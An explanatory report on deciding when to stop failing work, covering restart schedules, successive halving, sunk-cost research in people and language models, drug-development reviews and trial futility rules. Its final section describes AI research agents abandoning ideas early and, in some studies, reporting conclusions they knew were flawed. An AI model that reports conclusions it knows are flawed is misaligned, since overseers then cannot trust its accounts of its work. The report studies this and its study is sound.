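1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two. Of the first 15 runs, eight have a limit of 1 hour, four have 2 hours, two have 4 hours and one has 8 hours. The agent allots a total of eight hours to each length, which avoids committing too much time to any one guess.

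| Restart rule | Average time in the example |
|---|---|
| Restart after every hour | 10 hours |
| Luby sequence | 17 hours |
| Never restart | 90 hours |
| Double the limit after each failure | 111 hours |

The Luby sequence takes longer than the best fixed limit by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best average time. No method can give a better general guarantee without knowing the run times. But *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that this factor can make restarting slower than leaving a run alone. If every run takes exactly eight hours, the Luby sequence spends 24 hours on runs that are too short before one can finish.

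Ashur and Har-Peled offer two alternatives with similar guarantees. In one, the agent chooses each limit at random, with the probability of a limit of t hours proportional to 1/t². In the other, it suspends a run that reaches its limit and resumes it when a longer limit next comes up in the schedule. The second method suits a research agent whose harness can save its files and history, because a run stopped too early can then continue later.

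All these schedules need a sensible starting unit. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports that Luby schedules solved no coding tasks with one model, because none of them allowed a run long enough for that model to finish. Whether restarting or continuing is better can also depend on the model. On mathematical problems, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) found that always restarting lost far fewer solutions than always continuing with Muse Spark 1.2, but slightly more with Claude Opus 4.8.

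### Cutting many runs at once

Weitzman's model also leaves out parallel work. Machine-learning researchers often train many versions of a model with different settings at the same time to find the best one. Successive halving is a common way to stop weak versions early. The researcher trains every version for a short time, drops the worse half, doubles the training time for the rest, and repeats until one is left.

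In this example, four training runs would each take four hours to finish. The table gives each run's error, where lower is better. Brackets mark results the researcher never sees, because successive halving has already stopped the run.

| Run | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 24% | (21%) |
| B | 34% | 22% | 18% |
| C | 38% | (33%) | (31%) |
| D | 45% | (23%) | (12%) |

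After one hour, successive halving keeps runs A and B, and after two hours it keeps only B. It uses 8 hours of training in total, compared with 16 to finish all four runs. The saving grows with the number of runs. With 64 runs of up to 64 hours each, successive halving takes 256 hours instead of 4,096.

Successive halving needs no probabilities, prizes or forecasts, so it is much easier to use than the Gittins index. But it assumes that the runs that lead early will also lead at the end. It drops D, which has the worst error after one hour but would have finished with the best result. A model that learns in smaller steps can start slowly like this, and so can a research idea that needs several changes before any of them helps.

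Making the first cut later gives slow-starting runs more time to improve but takes more training. If the researcher waited two hours before dropping any run, the method would keep B and D and then find D's 12% error, using 12 hours instead of 8. The researcher can't know beforehand how long to wait, so Hyperband, an extension of the method, divides the budget among several rounds of successive halving. Some rounds start many runs and cut early, while others start fewer runs and give them longer.

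## Do sunk costs keep people and language models on failing projects?

The stopping threshold leaves out sunk costs, the money and time an agent has already spent, because no later decision can recover them. People often count these costs anyway and continue projects they would refuse to start today. Language models may have learned the same habit from text that people wrote.

### Staw's investment experiment

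The best-known experiment comes from Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students played an executive at a company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get $10 million for research and development. The other half were told that another executive had already chosen. All of them then saw five more years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or kept declining, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

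Students who had chosen a division themselves and then saw it decline gave it about $13 million. In the other three conditions, the division that had received the first investment got about $8 million to $9.5 million. Researchers now call this pattern escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or because one chose it. The first $10 million had been spent in all four conditions, so the sunk cost was the same for everyone and Staw's experiment mainly tested the effect of having made the choice.

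Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation in the condition where Staw's students had escalated. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave the task to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support.

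One change in procedure may explain part of the disagreement. Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues left this out because it wasn't part of the hypothesis. Writing a justification may commit people to their choice. If so, the original result is more relevant to research agents than the replication, since agents routinely write down why they chose an approach.

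### Ski trips, theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then noticed that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and couldn't return or sell either ticket. Even so, 33 of them chose the more expensive Michigan trip.

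Another version of the story weakens this result. A radio station offers a free trip to either place, with the same prices as before, so the winner has spent nothing. Of 86 students, 44 still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer compared the two versions to test whether having their own money at stake changed people's choices, and found no reliable difference. But the students may have assumed that a $100 trip must be better than a $50 one, regardless of what they read in the story. If so, the first version is weak evidence about sunk costs.

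Their field experiment avoids this problem. The first 60 people who asked for season tickets at a university theatre paid a randomly assigned price of $15 (full price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with either discount used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed reliably. This is fairly weak evidence, because each group had fewer than 20 members after Arkes and Blumer removed people who had bought tickets as couples.

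In the best-known of their stories, an airline company has spent $10 million on a research project to build a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the budget. A different group read that the company had spent nothing so far and that the rival was already selling the better plane. Only 10 of those 60 people said the company should put its last $1 million into building its own.

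The two groups were considering different purchases, though. Spending $1 million would produce a plane with $10 million of work in it if the project was already under way, but only $1 million of work if it was new. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. The planes were then equal, but the new one cost ten times as much to complete. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the low price of finishing, although a plane that is worse than its rival may not be worth even $1 million.

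Arkes and Blumer also asked students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those who read about the unfinished project gave it a 41% chance on average, and those who read about the new one gave it 34%. So past spending may affect the decision by making people more optimistic. In the running example, an agent that inflated its odds by the same proportion would quit on day 17 instead of day 14 and lose less than half a unit on average. A bias of this size would do little harm there, and it would keep the agent on the project much longer only if it kept growing with the amount spent.

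### How strong the effect is in people

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. On average, people with a larger sunk cost favoured the option they had invested in by half a standard deviation more than people with a smaller one or none. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the difference was 0.44 standard deviations. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one with the larger sunk cost will be keener to continue about 62% of the time.

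The sunk-cost effect is moderate, and it varied a great deal between studies. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues, players paid to sail to islands and then dug for treasure. Most of them ignored the fare when deciding whether to keep digging. Roth and colleagues warn that many studies don't separate spending from progress. A project that has used 90% of its budget is usually near its end, so people may continue because it is almost finished.

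Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles (2012) examined the causes more broadly in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of research on escalation. People escalated more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, when the project was close to completion and when feedback about it was unclear. One of the most powerful causes was a threat to the decision-maker's ego, which makes people want to save face. Research agents often get unclear feedback too, but it is much less obvious that they have an ego to protect.

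### What reduces escalation

Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip story to economics students who had covered the concept in their textbook and lectures that semester. About a third chose the more expensive trip, the same proportion as among psychology students who had never studied economics. Roth and colleagues also found no significant benefit from economic training across the studies they combined.

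Changing who decides is more promising. If people escalate to justify their own choice, someone who didn't make that choice should be freer to end the project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support. A company has to find and brief another manager, but a harness can pass the results to a new copy of the model in seconds. Whether the new copy would decide differently depends on whether the model escalates to justify its own choices.

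The wording of the choice may also matter. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (2018), Sleesman advises people to ask whether to continue or pursue an alternative, instead of whether to continue or quit, because this makes them think about what else they could do with the time and money. The stopping threshold already includes this comparison. The advice may also help against another reason people stay on failing projects, the urge to do something after bad news, because switching projects also satisfies that urge.

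### When past spending is a good reason to continue

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people who seem to be influenced by sunk costs are often behaving sensibly. Past spending can provide information about a project's prospects, reduce the work remaining, or leave too little money and time to start anything else. Abandoning a project may also damage a reputation worth protecting.

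Time already spent can be evidence about whether to continue, as it is for someone waiting for a bus. If buses come every 30 minutes and someone has waited 20, the next one is at most 10 minutes away, so the wait so far is a reason to stay. But if the service may have ended for the night, a long wait suggests that no bus is coming. Similarly, when a research agent is running a training job of known length, each day brings the result closer. When it is testing an idea that may be unworkable, as in the running example, each failed day is evidence against continuing.

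An agent's past decisions can also be informative. Suppose an agent has lost its early results from its context and knows only that it reviewed them three times and carried on. Those decisions are some evidence that the results were encouraging, but weaker evidence if the agent tends to overrate its chances. Kaddour and colleagues found this tendency in the agents they tested. The agent would do better to reopen the saved results if it can.

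The reason for continuing that applies most clearly to agents is that less work remains. Suppose a project uses 2 units a day for 20 days and then certainly returns 30 units. It isn't worth starting, because it uses 40 units to gain 30. But an agent that has mistakenly done the first ten days should finish, since the last ten use only 20 units and return 30. The same is true at any point after the first five days. Working code, cleaned data and trained models can all reduce the remaining work, but only if the agent can still use them.

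Limits on time and money can matter in a similar way. An agent with four days left can't switch to an approach that needs a week, so a weak line of inquiry may be the best one available.

The argument from reputation applies least to agents. A manager who cancels a project may look like someone who chose badly, and a company that often pulls out of joint ventures may struggle to find partners. An agent working alone has no career and may not remember its earlier projects. The argument could still apply if people or other agents have planned their work around its promise to finish. The agent should then count the harm of breaking that promise, but it still has no reason to count what it has already spent.

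### A language model as the investor

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of Staw's task to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies. In the first study, o4-mini decided alone, in the same four conditions Staw used.

| Who made the first investment | Division then declined | Division then recovered |
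|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The figures are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that o4-mini gave to the division that had received the first investment. Staw's students gave the most money to a division they had chosen themselves that then declined. The model gave such a division the least, and never more than $8 million in 500 trials. It gave slightly less when it had made the first choice itself. For this model, at least, the experiment gives no reason to expect that a new copy would abandon a failing project sooner than the copy that started it.

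In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment in a division. When the division had declined and he proposed investing more in it, the model supported him in none of 500 trials. The other advisory results are hard to interpret. Barkett and colleagues report that the model backed moving money out of a recovering division 86% of the time, but out of a declining one only 13% of the time. That would be odd advice, so it is unclear how they scored the answers.

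### Two models and a man with stock options

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. In one version, a vice-president made the decision and an assistant only advised. The pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). In the other version, the two decided jointly as equals and escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%).

If this result holds up, adding a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, as people often do, could backfire when the agents discuss whether to continue. Here two equals did far worse than one model alone. But every trial involved a division that the models had chosen and that had declined. Without trials in which someone else had chosen the division, or in which it had recovered, the study can't show that the past investment caused the result. The equals may have favoured that division for some other reason and then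 agreed with each other. Some of the figures also conflict. The study gives the average share of the money going to consumer products as 46% in one version and 99% in the other, but 49% overall, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size.

In the fourth study, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a rival division was gaining. His stock options depended on the declining division, his job was insecure, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college tuition to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

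The stock options may have made this rational for the character. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value if the shares rise above that price but can't be worth less than zero. Someone whose options depend on a struggling division benefits from an attempt to rescue it, even if the attempt will probably fail and the company would do better to fund the rival. A character who cared only about his options would have given the division all the funding. The model never gave it more than 83.6%, so its choices may have reflected the company's interests as well as his.

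That would be a conflict of interest rather than a sunk cost. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could give the same options to a newly hired executive, or keep the twenty years of support and tie the options to the whole company. Barkett and colleagues tested neither version. They also told the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation and legacy, which comes close to asking it to act out the bias.

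The study shows that a few paragraphs of background can lead a model to fund a failing division generously after dropping it in another setting. A research agent's instructions will rarely mention a divorce, but they may describe the agent as the champion of an approach or ask it to make a particular method succeed, and either might have a similar effect.

### Tests of other models

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, for a sunk-cost effect. Bose compared how often the model chose to continue a project when a story mentioned an earlier investment and when it didn't. In people, mentioning the investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points.

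The prompts either named the psychological effect being tested or presented the task as routine work. They used either the textbook story or invented projects that the model was less likely to have seen in training. Bose also ran the tests with no personality description, with a sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative, and with one describing it as sceptical and independent. Each of the twelve combinations had 160 answers. The effect was exactly zero in nine combinations and less than 2 points in the other three.

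Naming the experiment didn't make the model show the sunk-cost effect, even though the effect is famous. Naming did matter in another of Bose's tests, in which scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of some lines. The model never copied them when the task looked routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. It seems to have reproduced the result from its training data.

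However, the stories made the right answer clear by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If the model almost never continued in either version, mentioning the earlier investment had little chance to make a difference. The finding shows that gpt-oss-120B can disregard a sunk cost when the story spells out the better choice, but the better choice is rarely spelled out in research.

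Other models have given similar results. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that tested eight models and found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all of them.

The evidence that a model deciding alone has the bias is weaker. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all released in 2024, on a set of judgement biases that includes sunk costs. Prompts written to trigger the biases shifted the models' answers by about 3 to 8 percentage points on average. That average includes other biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number, so the effect of sunk costs alone could be larger, smaller or zero. When prompts warned the models against such errors, accuracy on the judgement questions fell by 4.4%. A reminder about sunk costs may therefore help a model no more than an economics course helped the students.

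### From a one-page story to a project lasting days

Even people's answers to hypothetical stories are a doubtful guide to their behaviour. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in such stories. When the same participants made actual decisions in a task, the effect reversed, and those who had invested more were less inclined to continue. A language model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it does.

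The investment story also presents an easier decision than the one a research agent faces. The model divides money between two divisions with clear financial records. A research agent may have no alternative ready when an idea is failing, and its results may be too noisy to show whether the idea is failing. People are more likely to keep investing in failing projects when feedback is unclear, so stories with clear feedback may miss a bias that would appear in research.

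The past investment in the stories also differs from an agent's. It takes up a few sentences, and the model has made at most one earlier choice. After several days, an agent may have written thousands of lines of plans, code and explanations of why its approach should work. A language model produces each new word from the text in its context, so a long record of arguments for one approach could make it more likely to continue with that approach. If the record contains enough failures, it could make the model less likely to continue. Barkett and colleagues studied paired models partly because escalation might need a longer engagement than a single answer allows, but three rounds of messages are still very short compared with a research run.

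If an agent persists with failing work in a real run, sunk costs are only one possible cause. The agent may overestimate its chances of success, which in the running example could keep it working weeks too long even though it ignored past spending. It may also have instructions to deliver a positive result, or a harness that doesn't allow it to quit.

Researchers can separate these causes more easily in agents than in people, because they can copy an agent partway through a project. They could give two copies the same files, results and remaining budget but different histories. One copy would read that it had chosen the approach itself and spent $2,000 on it. The other would read that it had inherited the work from another agent at no cost. Both would face the same prospects, so if the first copy continued more often, the cause would have to be either the spending or the choice. Researchers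 could find out which mattered by adding two more copies, one told that it had chosen the approach but spent nothing, and one told that it had inherited the approach after spending $2,000 on other work.

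## How do companies and clinical trials decide to stop a research project?

Regulators eventually approve only about 7% of the drugs that enter human trials, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), so drug companies have a lot of experience stopping projects. Like many other companies, they use formal reviews and set the terms for stopping before anyone has results to defend. Some clinical trials also have a statistical rule for ending the trial if it is unlikely to succeed.

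### Stage-gate review

About three-quarters of US product developers use some form of stage-gate review, according to studies that the management researcher Robert Cooper cites in *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*. The method divides a project into stages and puts a formal decision on whether to continue, called a gate, before each one.

At a gate, the project's leader reports what the team learned in the last stage. Gatekeepers then judge the project against criteria that the company applies to all its projects. Stage-Gate, the business behind the trademark, lists six: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's core skills, and financial reward relative to risk. In Stage-Gate's model, the gatekeepers are senior leaders, so the people who run the project don't decide whether it continues.

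The gatekeepers can choose go, kill, hold or recycle. Hold pauses the project, and recycle returns it to the previous stage for more work, much as an agent might redesign an experiment. A go decision funds only the next stage and sets the date of the next gate.

Paying for one stage at a time can save a great deal. Phase I drug trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III trials test it on up to several thousand patients. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, quote average costs of $15.2 million, $23.5 million and $86.3 million for the three phases. A company that committed itself to all three would spend $125 million on every drug. By Citeline's figures, 47.3% of drugs pass Phase I and 28% of those pass Phase II, so a company that pays phase by phase spends

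15.2 + 0.473 × 23.5 + 0.473 × 0.28 × 86.3

or about $38 million per drug on average. The costs are decades older than the success rates, so this is only an illustration.

### Criteria that can end a project

"Technical feasibility" is a heading rather than a test, and a determined team can argue almost any project past it. A kill criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the project ends. These invented examples show the difference between a criterion that binds and one that doesn't:

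| Project | Too vague to bind | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| A cancer drug | Stop if early results are disappointing | Stop if tumours have shrunk in fewer than 4 of the first 40 patients after 12 weeks, as judged by outside reviewers |
| A training method | Stop if it isn't promising after reasonable tuning | Stop if, after 20 tuning runs, its average error over five random seeds isn't at least 2% below that of a baseline tuned equally hard |

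If a stopping rule calls for "reasonable" tuning, a team can always say that its tuning hasn't been reasonable yet. Usable rules leave less to argue about because they specify what to measure, what threshold to apply and when to decide.

A company can also calculate the error rates of a precise criterion before the project begins, which it can't do for a vague one like "disappointing". A drug that shrinks tumours in 20% of patients would fail the 40-patient test only about 3% of the time, while one that does so in 5% would fail about 86% of the time. If the company thinks 3% is too high a risk of abandoning the more effective drug, it can lower the threshold or test more patients.

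Gates can still fail to stop projects. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examines the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, where commitment to projects escalated through the process meant to limit it. In the early stages, the market was too uncertain for anyone to disprove a team's business case. By the time better information arrived, people were focused on finishing and had little interest in updating the case. If someone did revise it downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely.

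In *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, Klingebiel and Rammer (2021) compared companies that drop projects during development with companies that don't. Those that drop projects ran more of them, released money in steps, employed dedicated portfolio managers and rewarded staff for abandoning projects efficiently. This doesn't prove that any of these practices caused the companies to drop projects. Running more projects plausibly helps, though, because a manager with several good uses for the money can see what else it could fund if a weak project were dropped.

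### Small companies with one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002 to study what happens when a company has nothing else to work on. Mature companies had drugs on the market and usually many more in development, while early-stage companies had none on the market and often only one in trials.

| | Early-stage companies | Mature companies |
|---|---|---|
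| Drugs in Phase I | 96 | 139 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 61% | 45% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Phase II drugs that moved to Phase III within three years | 14% | 35% |

The early-stage companies advanced more of their drugs and then got worse results. Poorer drugs could explain the worse results, but not why the companies advanced more of them.

Guedj and Scharfstein argue that the managers continued because they had a personal stake in doing so. If they dropped their only drug, they might lose the company or the value of their expertise. In the running example, suppose a manager gains 1 unit for each day the project continues and counts this alongside the company's interests. The project then continues until day 22 instead of day 14, and the company's average return falls from 16.1 units to 13.6.

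The pattern was stronger among early-stage companies with more cash. Those with at least $30 million moved 76% of their drugs to Phase II, and only 1 of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Those with less cash behaved more like mature companies, perhaps because they had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial.

Small companies don't seem to have accepted longer odds in pursuit of bigger rewards, since their drugs were no more novel on average and the few that reached the market sold less. Guedj and Scharfstein discuss an earlier study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, which found a similar but weaker pattern and attributed it to large companies' greater experience of running trials. Experience could explain large companies' better Phase II results, but it less readily explains why small companies with plenty of cash did worst.

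Over-optimism explains the evidence about as well as self-interest does, and Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that their model can't separate the two. Over-optimism is more relevant to research agents, which have no job to lose but often overestimate their chances of success.

### AstraZeneca's 5R review

Only 4% of AstraZeneca's candidate drugs got from selection through Phase III between 2005 and 2010. To improve its decisions, the company began in 2011 to judge projects on five criteria, the "5Rs". A drug must act on the right target in the body, reach the right tissue, be safe enough, suit the right patients and have the right commercial prospects. The success rate for 2012 to 2016 was 19%, and AstraZeneca (2021) attributes the increase to the framework and to choosing quality over quantity.

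The industry average fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, according to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*, so a general improvement in drug development can't explain the rise. But alongside its reviews, AstraZeneca changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, selected patients and tested safety, according to *Six decades of evidence*. Because these changes were simultaneous, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The share of AstraZeneca's pipeline that used precision medicine, which matches drugs to the patients most likely to benefit, also rose from 10% in 2009 to 90%, and such drugs may succeed more often regardless of who reviews them.

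BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they don't show whether the framework helps with new biology. The framework's effect is also hard to judge because many of the drugs that succeeded by 2016 must already have been in development when the new reviews began. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, drugs that advanced took more than four years on average to get from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase III.

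A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more successful drugs. A company that starts developing 100 drugs and succeeds with 4 has a rate of 4%. If it starts only 21 and still succeeds with 4, the rate is 19%. It has saved a lot of money but has no more medicines to sell, and no one can tell from the rate whether any of the 79 drugs it didn't start would have worked.

### Stopping a trial for futility

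A clinical trial's organisers may check partway through whether it still has a reasonable chance of success. Stopping because the chance is too low is called stopping for futility. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability, given the results so far, that the final result will be statistically significant.

The calculation uses a test statistic, z, which compares the difference between the treated and untreated patients with the amount of random variation. In a typical trial, the treatment succeeds if z is above 1.96 at the end. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula

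conditional power = Φ[ (z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) ]

Here t is the fraction of the data collected, z is the test statistic so far, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. θ is the average final value of z expected if the treatment has the effect the organisers assume. They have to assume an effect because the trial hasn't yet measured it precisely.

Suppose a trial is halfway through and z is 0.5. The planners gave the trial a 90% chance of success if the treatment works as well as they assumed (90% power), which makes θ equal to 3.24. The first half contributes 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.35, to the final z, so the second half must contribute at least 1.61. If the planned effect is real, the second half will add 1.62 on average, and the chance of success is about 51%. If the second half only repeats the first, it will add another 0.35, and the chance is about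 4%.

| Assumed effect in the second half | θ | Average final z | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0.35 | 1% |
| Same as in the first half | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4% |
| Optimistic estimate from the first half | 2.52 | 1.61 | 31% |
| As planned | 3.24 | 1.97 | 51% |

A common rule is to stop if conditional power falls below 20%. The same results would end the trial under the assumption in the second row but let it continue under the one in the fourth. Half a trial gives only a rough estimate of the effect, so conditional power depends heavily on what is assumed about the second half. Assuming the planned effect means ignoring the disappointing data, while assuming the current trend means ignoring whatever evidence persuaded people to run the trial.

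Bayes' rule can combine the two. If the treatment was initially equally likely to have the planned effect or no effect, a z of 0.5 lowers the probability of the planned effect to about 19%. Averaging the first and last rows of the table with these weights gives a 10% chance of success. Whether 10% is enough to continue depends on the value of a success and the cost of the second half. A fixed limit of 20% doesn't account for either.

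### What each assumption gets wrong

Calculating conditional power from the current trend often leads organisers to abandon effective treatments. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues consider a trial with 90% power, which would miss an effective treatment 10% of the time if it always ran to the end. If the organisers check six times and stop whenever conditional power on the current trend is below 20%, they miss an effective treatment 31% of the time. If they use the planned effect instead, the figure is at most 12.5%, however often they check. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues therefore recommend using the planned effect for the main calculation.

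But assuming the planned effect leads to more false continues. Edwards, Walters and Julious (2023), in *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials*, replayed the data from 14 completed trials, some with several outcomes, using a limit of 10%. Under the planned effect, only one of the six results that ended without significance had fallen below the limit by halfway, and three stayed above it until at least 85% of the way through. Under the current trend, almost all the results that ended in success would have fallen below the limit before 30% of the data were in. Edwards and colleagues recalculated after every patient, so a noisy measure had far more chances to cross the limit than it would in a real trial.

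They suggest considering the optimistic end of the range of effects that fits the data so far, as in the third row of the table. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues describe another option, reverse conditional power, which needs no assumption about the effect. It is the probability that a trial that ended only just significant would have looked this bad at the same point. In the example, this probability is about 10%, well above the 2.5% at which they suggest stopping.

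A trial can also become futile because it can no longer show whether a treatment works. ACTIV-4B tested drugs against blood clots in COVID-19 patients who weren't in hospital. Its planners expected 4% to 8% of untreated patients to die, be hospitalised or have a serious clot or similar event. Across all four groups, only 5 of the 558 patients who began treatment had any of these outcomes. The organisers stopped the trial because there would be too few events to compare the treatments, so the early stop isn't evidence that the drugs failed.

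Many trial reports poorly explain the decision to stop. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of the reports that cited futility gave no statistical details. Eleven gave a value for conditional power, but only two stated which effect had been assumed. Readers of the other nine can't tell whether a low value reflects bad results or a pessimistic assumption.

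### A trial that succeeded after stopping

Companies rarely learn that they have stopped a good project. LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, is an exception because researchers continued to analyse the patients already enrolled. In March 2011, with just under half the planned data, the trial's conditional power (the chance of a statistically significant final result if the current trend continued) was 10%. The trial's limit was 20%, so the monitoring board recommended that it stop enrolling patients. The final analysis in 2012 found that the drug had significantly delayed the progression of the disease.

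Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power at the time of the decision would have been 62%, assuming the planned treatment effect. The measure also changed between the interim check, which used the trial doctors' judgement of whether a patient's cancer had progressed, and the final analysis, which used central reviewers' judgement. A kill criterion based on one measure can therefore stop a project that would succeed on another.

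The loss to patients may have been small. *Antiangiogenesis for Advanced Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer in the Era of Immunotherapy* reports that the drug delayed progression from 3.6 to 4.4 months but was not shown to help patients live longer. Stopping was a false kill by the trial's definition of success, but not necessarily a bad decision about resources.

There is even less evidence on wrongly stopped projects outside medicine. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) cites estimates that in some industries 40% to more than 80% of projects continue when they shouldn't. It notes that wrongly stopped projects are harder to count, because companies often discover the mistake only when a competitor succeeds. Its experiments also suggest that a manager who regrets stopping a good project may continue the next bad one for too long.

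### What research agents can borrow

Setting stopping criteria in advance should suit agents well. An agent can write a precise criterion in seconds, and its harness can save it where the agent can't quietly change it. If exploratory work shows that the criterion used the wrong measure, as it sometimes will, the agent should be able to propose a new one, but it should test the research idea on new results. Otherwise it could choose whichever measure makes the existing results look good.

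If an agent has planned a fixed comparison, such as 20 training runs with each of two methods, it can calculate conditional power after ten. It should record beforehand which effect it will assume. Conditional power is much less useful for open-ended exploration, where the agent has neither a planned number of experiments nor an expected effect.

Staged budgets are also easy to apply to research agents, because a harness can release money or GPU time one stage at a time. The case for a separate decider is less clear. A senior manager at a drug company has other drugs to spend the money on and doesn't depend on any one of them. A second copy of the same model, shown only the failing project, has no other projects to fund and may be just as optimistic as the first. Giving the decider several lines of inquiry and one budget to divide among them would probably help more.

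Agents also lack the base rates that companies have. A drug company can start from the record of thousands of earlier trials and narrow the comparison to similar drugs. A harness that runs hundreds of short projects could build its own record, but the rates might change with each new model or kind of problem.

Finally, a formal review before the next stage may cost more than it saves. A Phase III trial costs tens of millions of dollars, so it is worth spending a few days of managers' time to avoid a bad one. But suppose an agent's review uses $5 of model time and correctly stops one line of inquiry in five. Even if it never stops a good line, the review saves money only if the next stage would cost more than $25. If the next experiment costs $2, the agent should skip the review and run the experiment.

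## What do research agents do when their work is failing?

Research agents can abandon some ideas too early and persist with others too long in a single project. In the most closely studied cases, they dropped their most ambitious ideas after a few hours of weak tests. They then spent days polishing what was left, although their own reviewer rejected every draft. Larger studies have observed agents quitting early, running out of time and reporting conclusions they had already found to be flawed.

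### Two questions from unpublished papers

Most tests of research agents use tasks with an automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test open-ended research, so in 2026 they ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

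One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers for that data.

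Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a budget of $3,000 of model use and six days, including a one-day extension, and could check at any time how much was left. It could also send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
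|---|---|---|
| Original authors' score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Early decisions | Planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
| Acceptances from its own reviewer | None | None |
| Share of model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU machines that kept crashing. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents began to struggle when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

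### Ideas dropped within hours

The agent working on personality traits had planned to compare three methods. It tried one, got some positive results and never tested the other two. It had also aimed to show that the traits would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but it gave up that claim after one early test found no effect.

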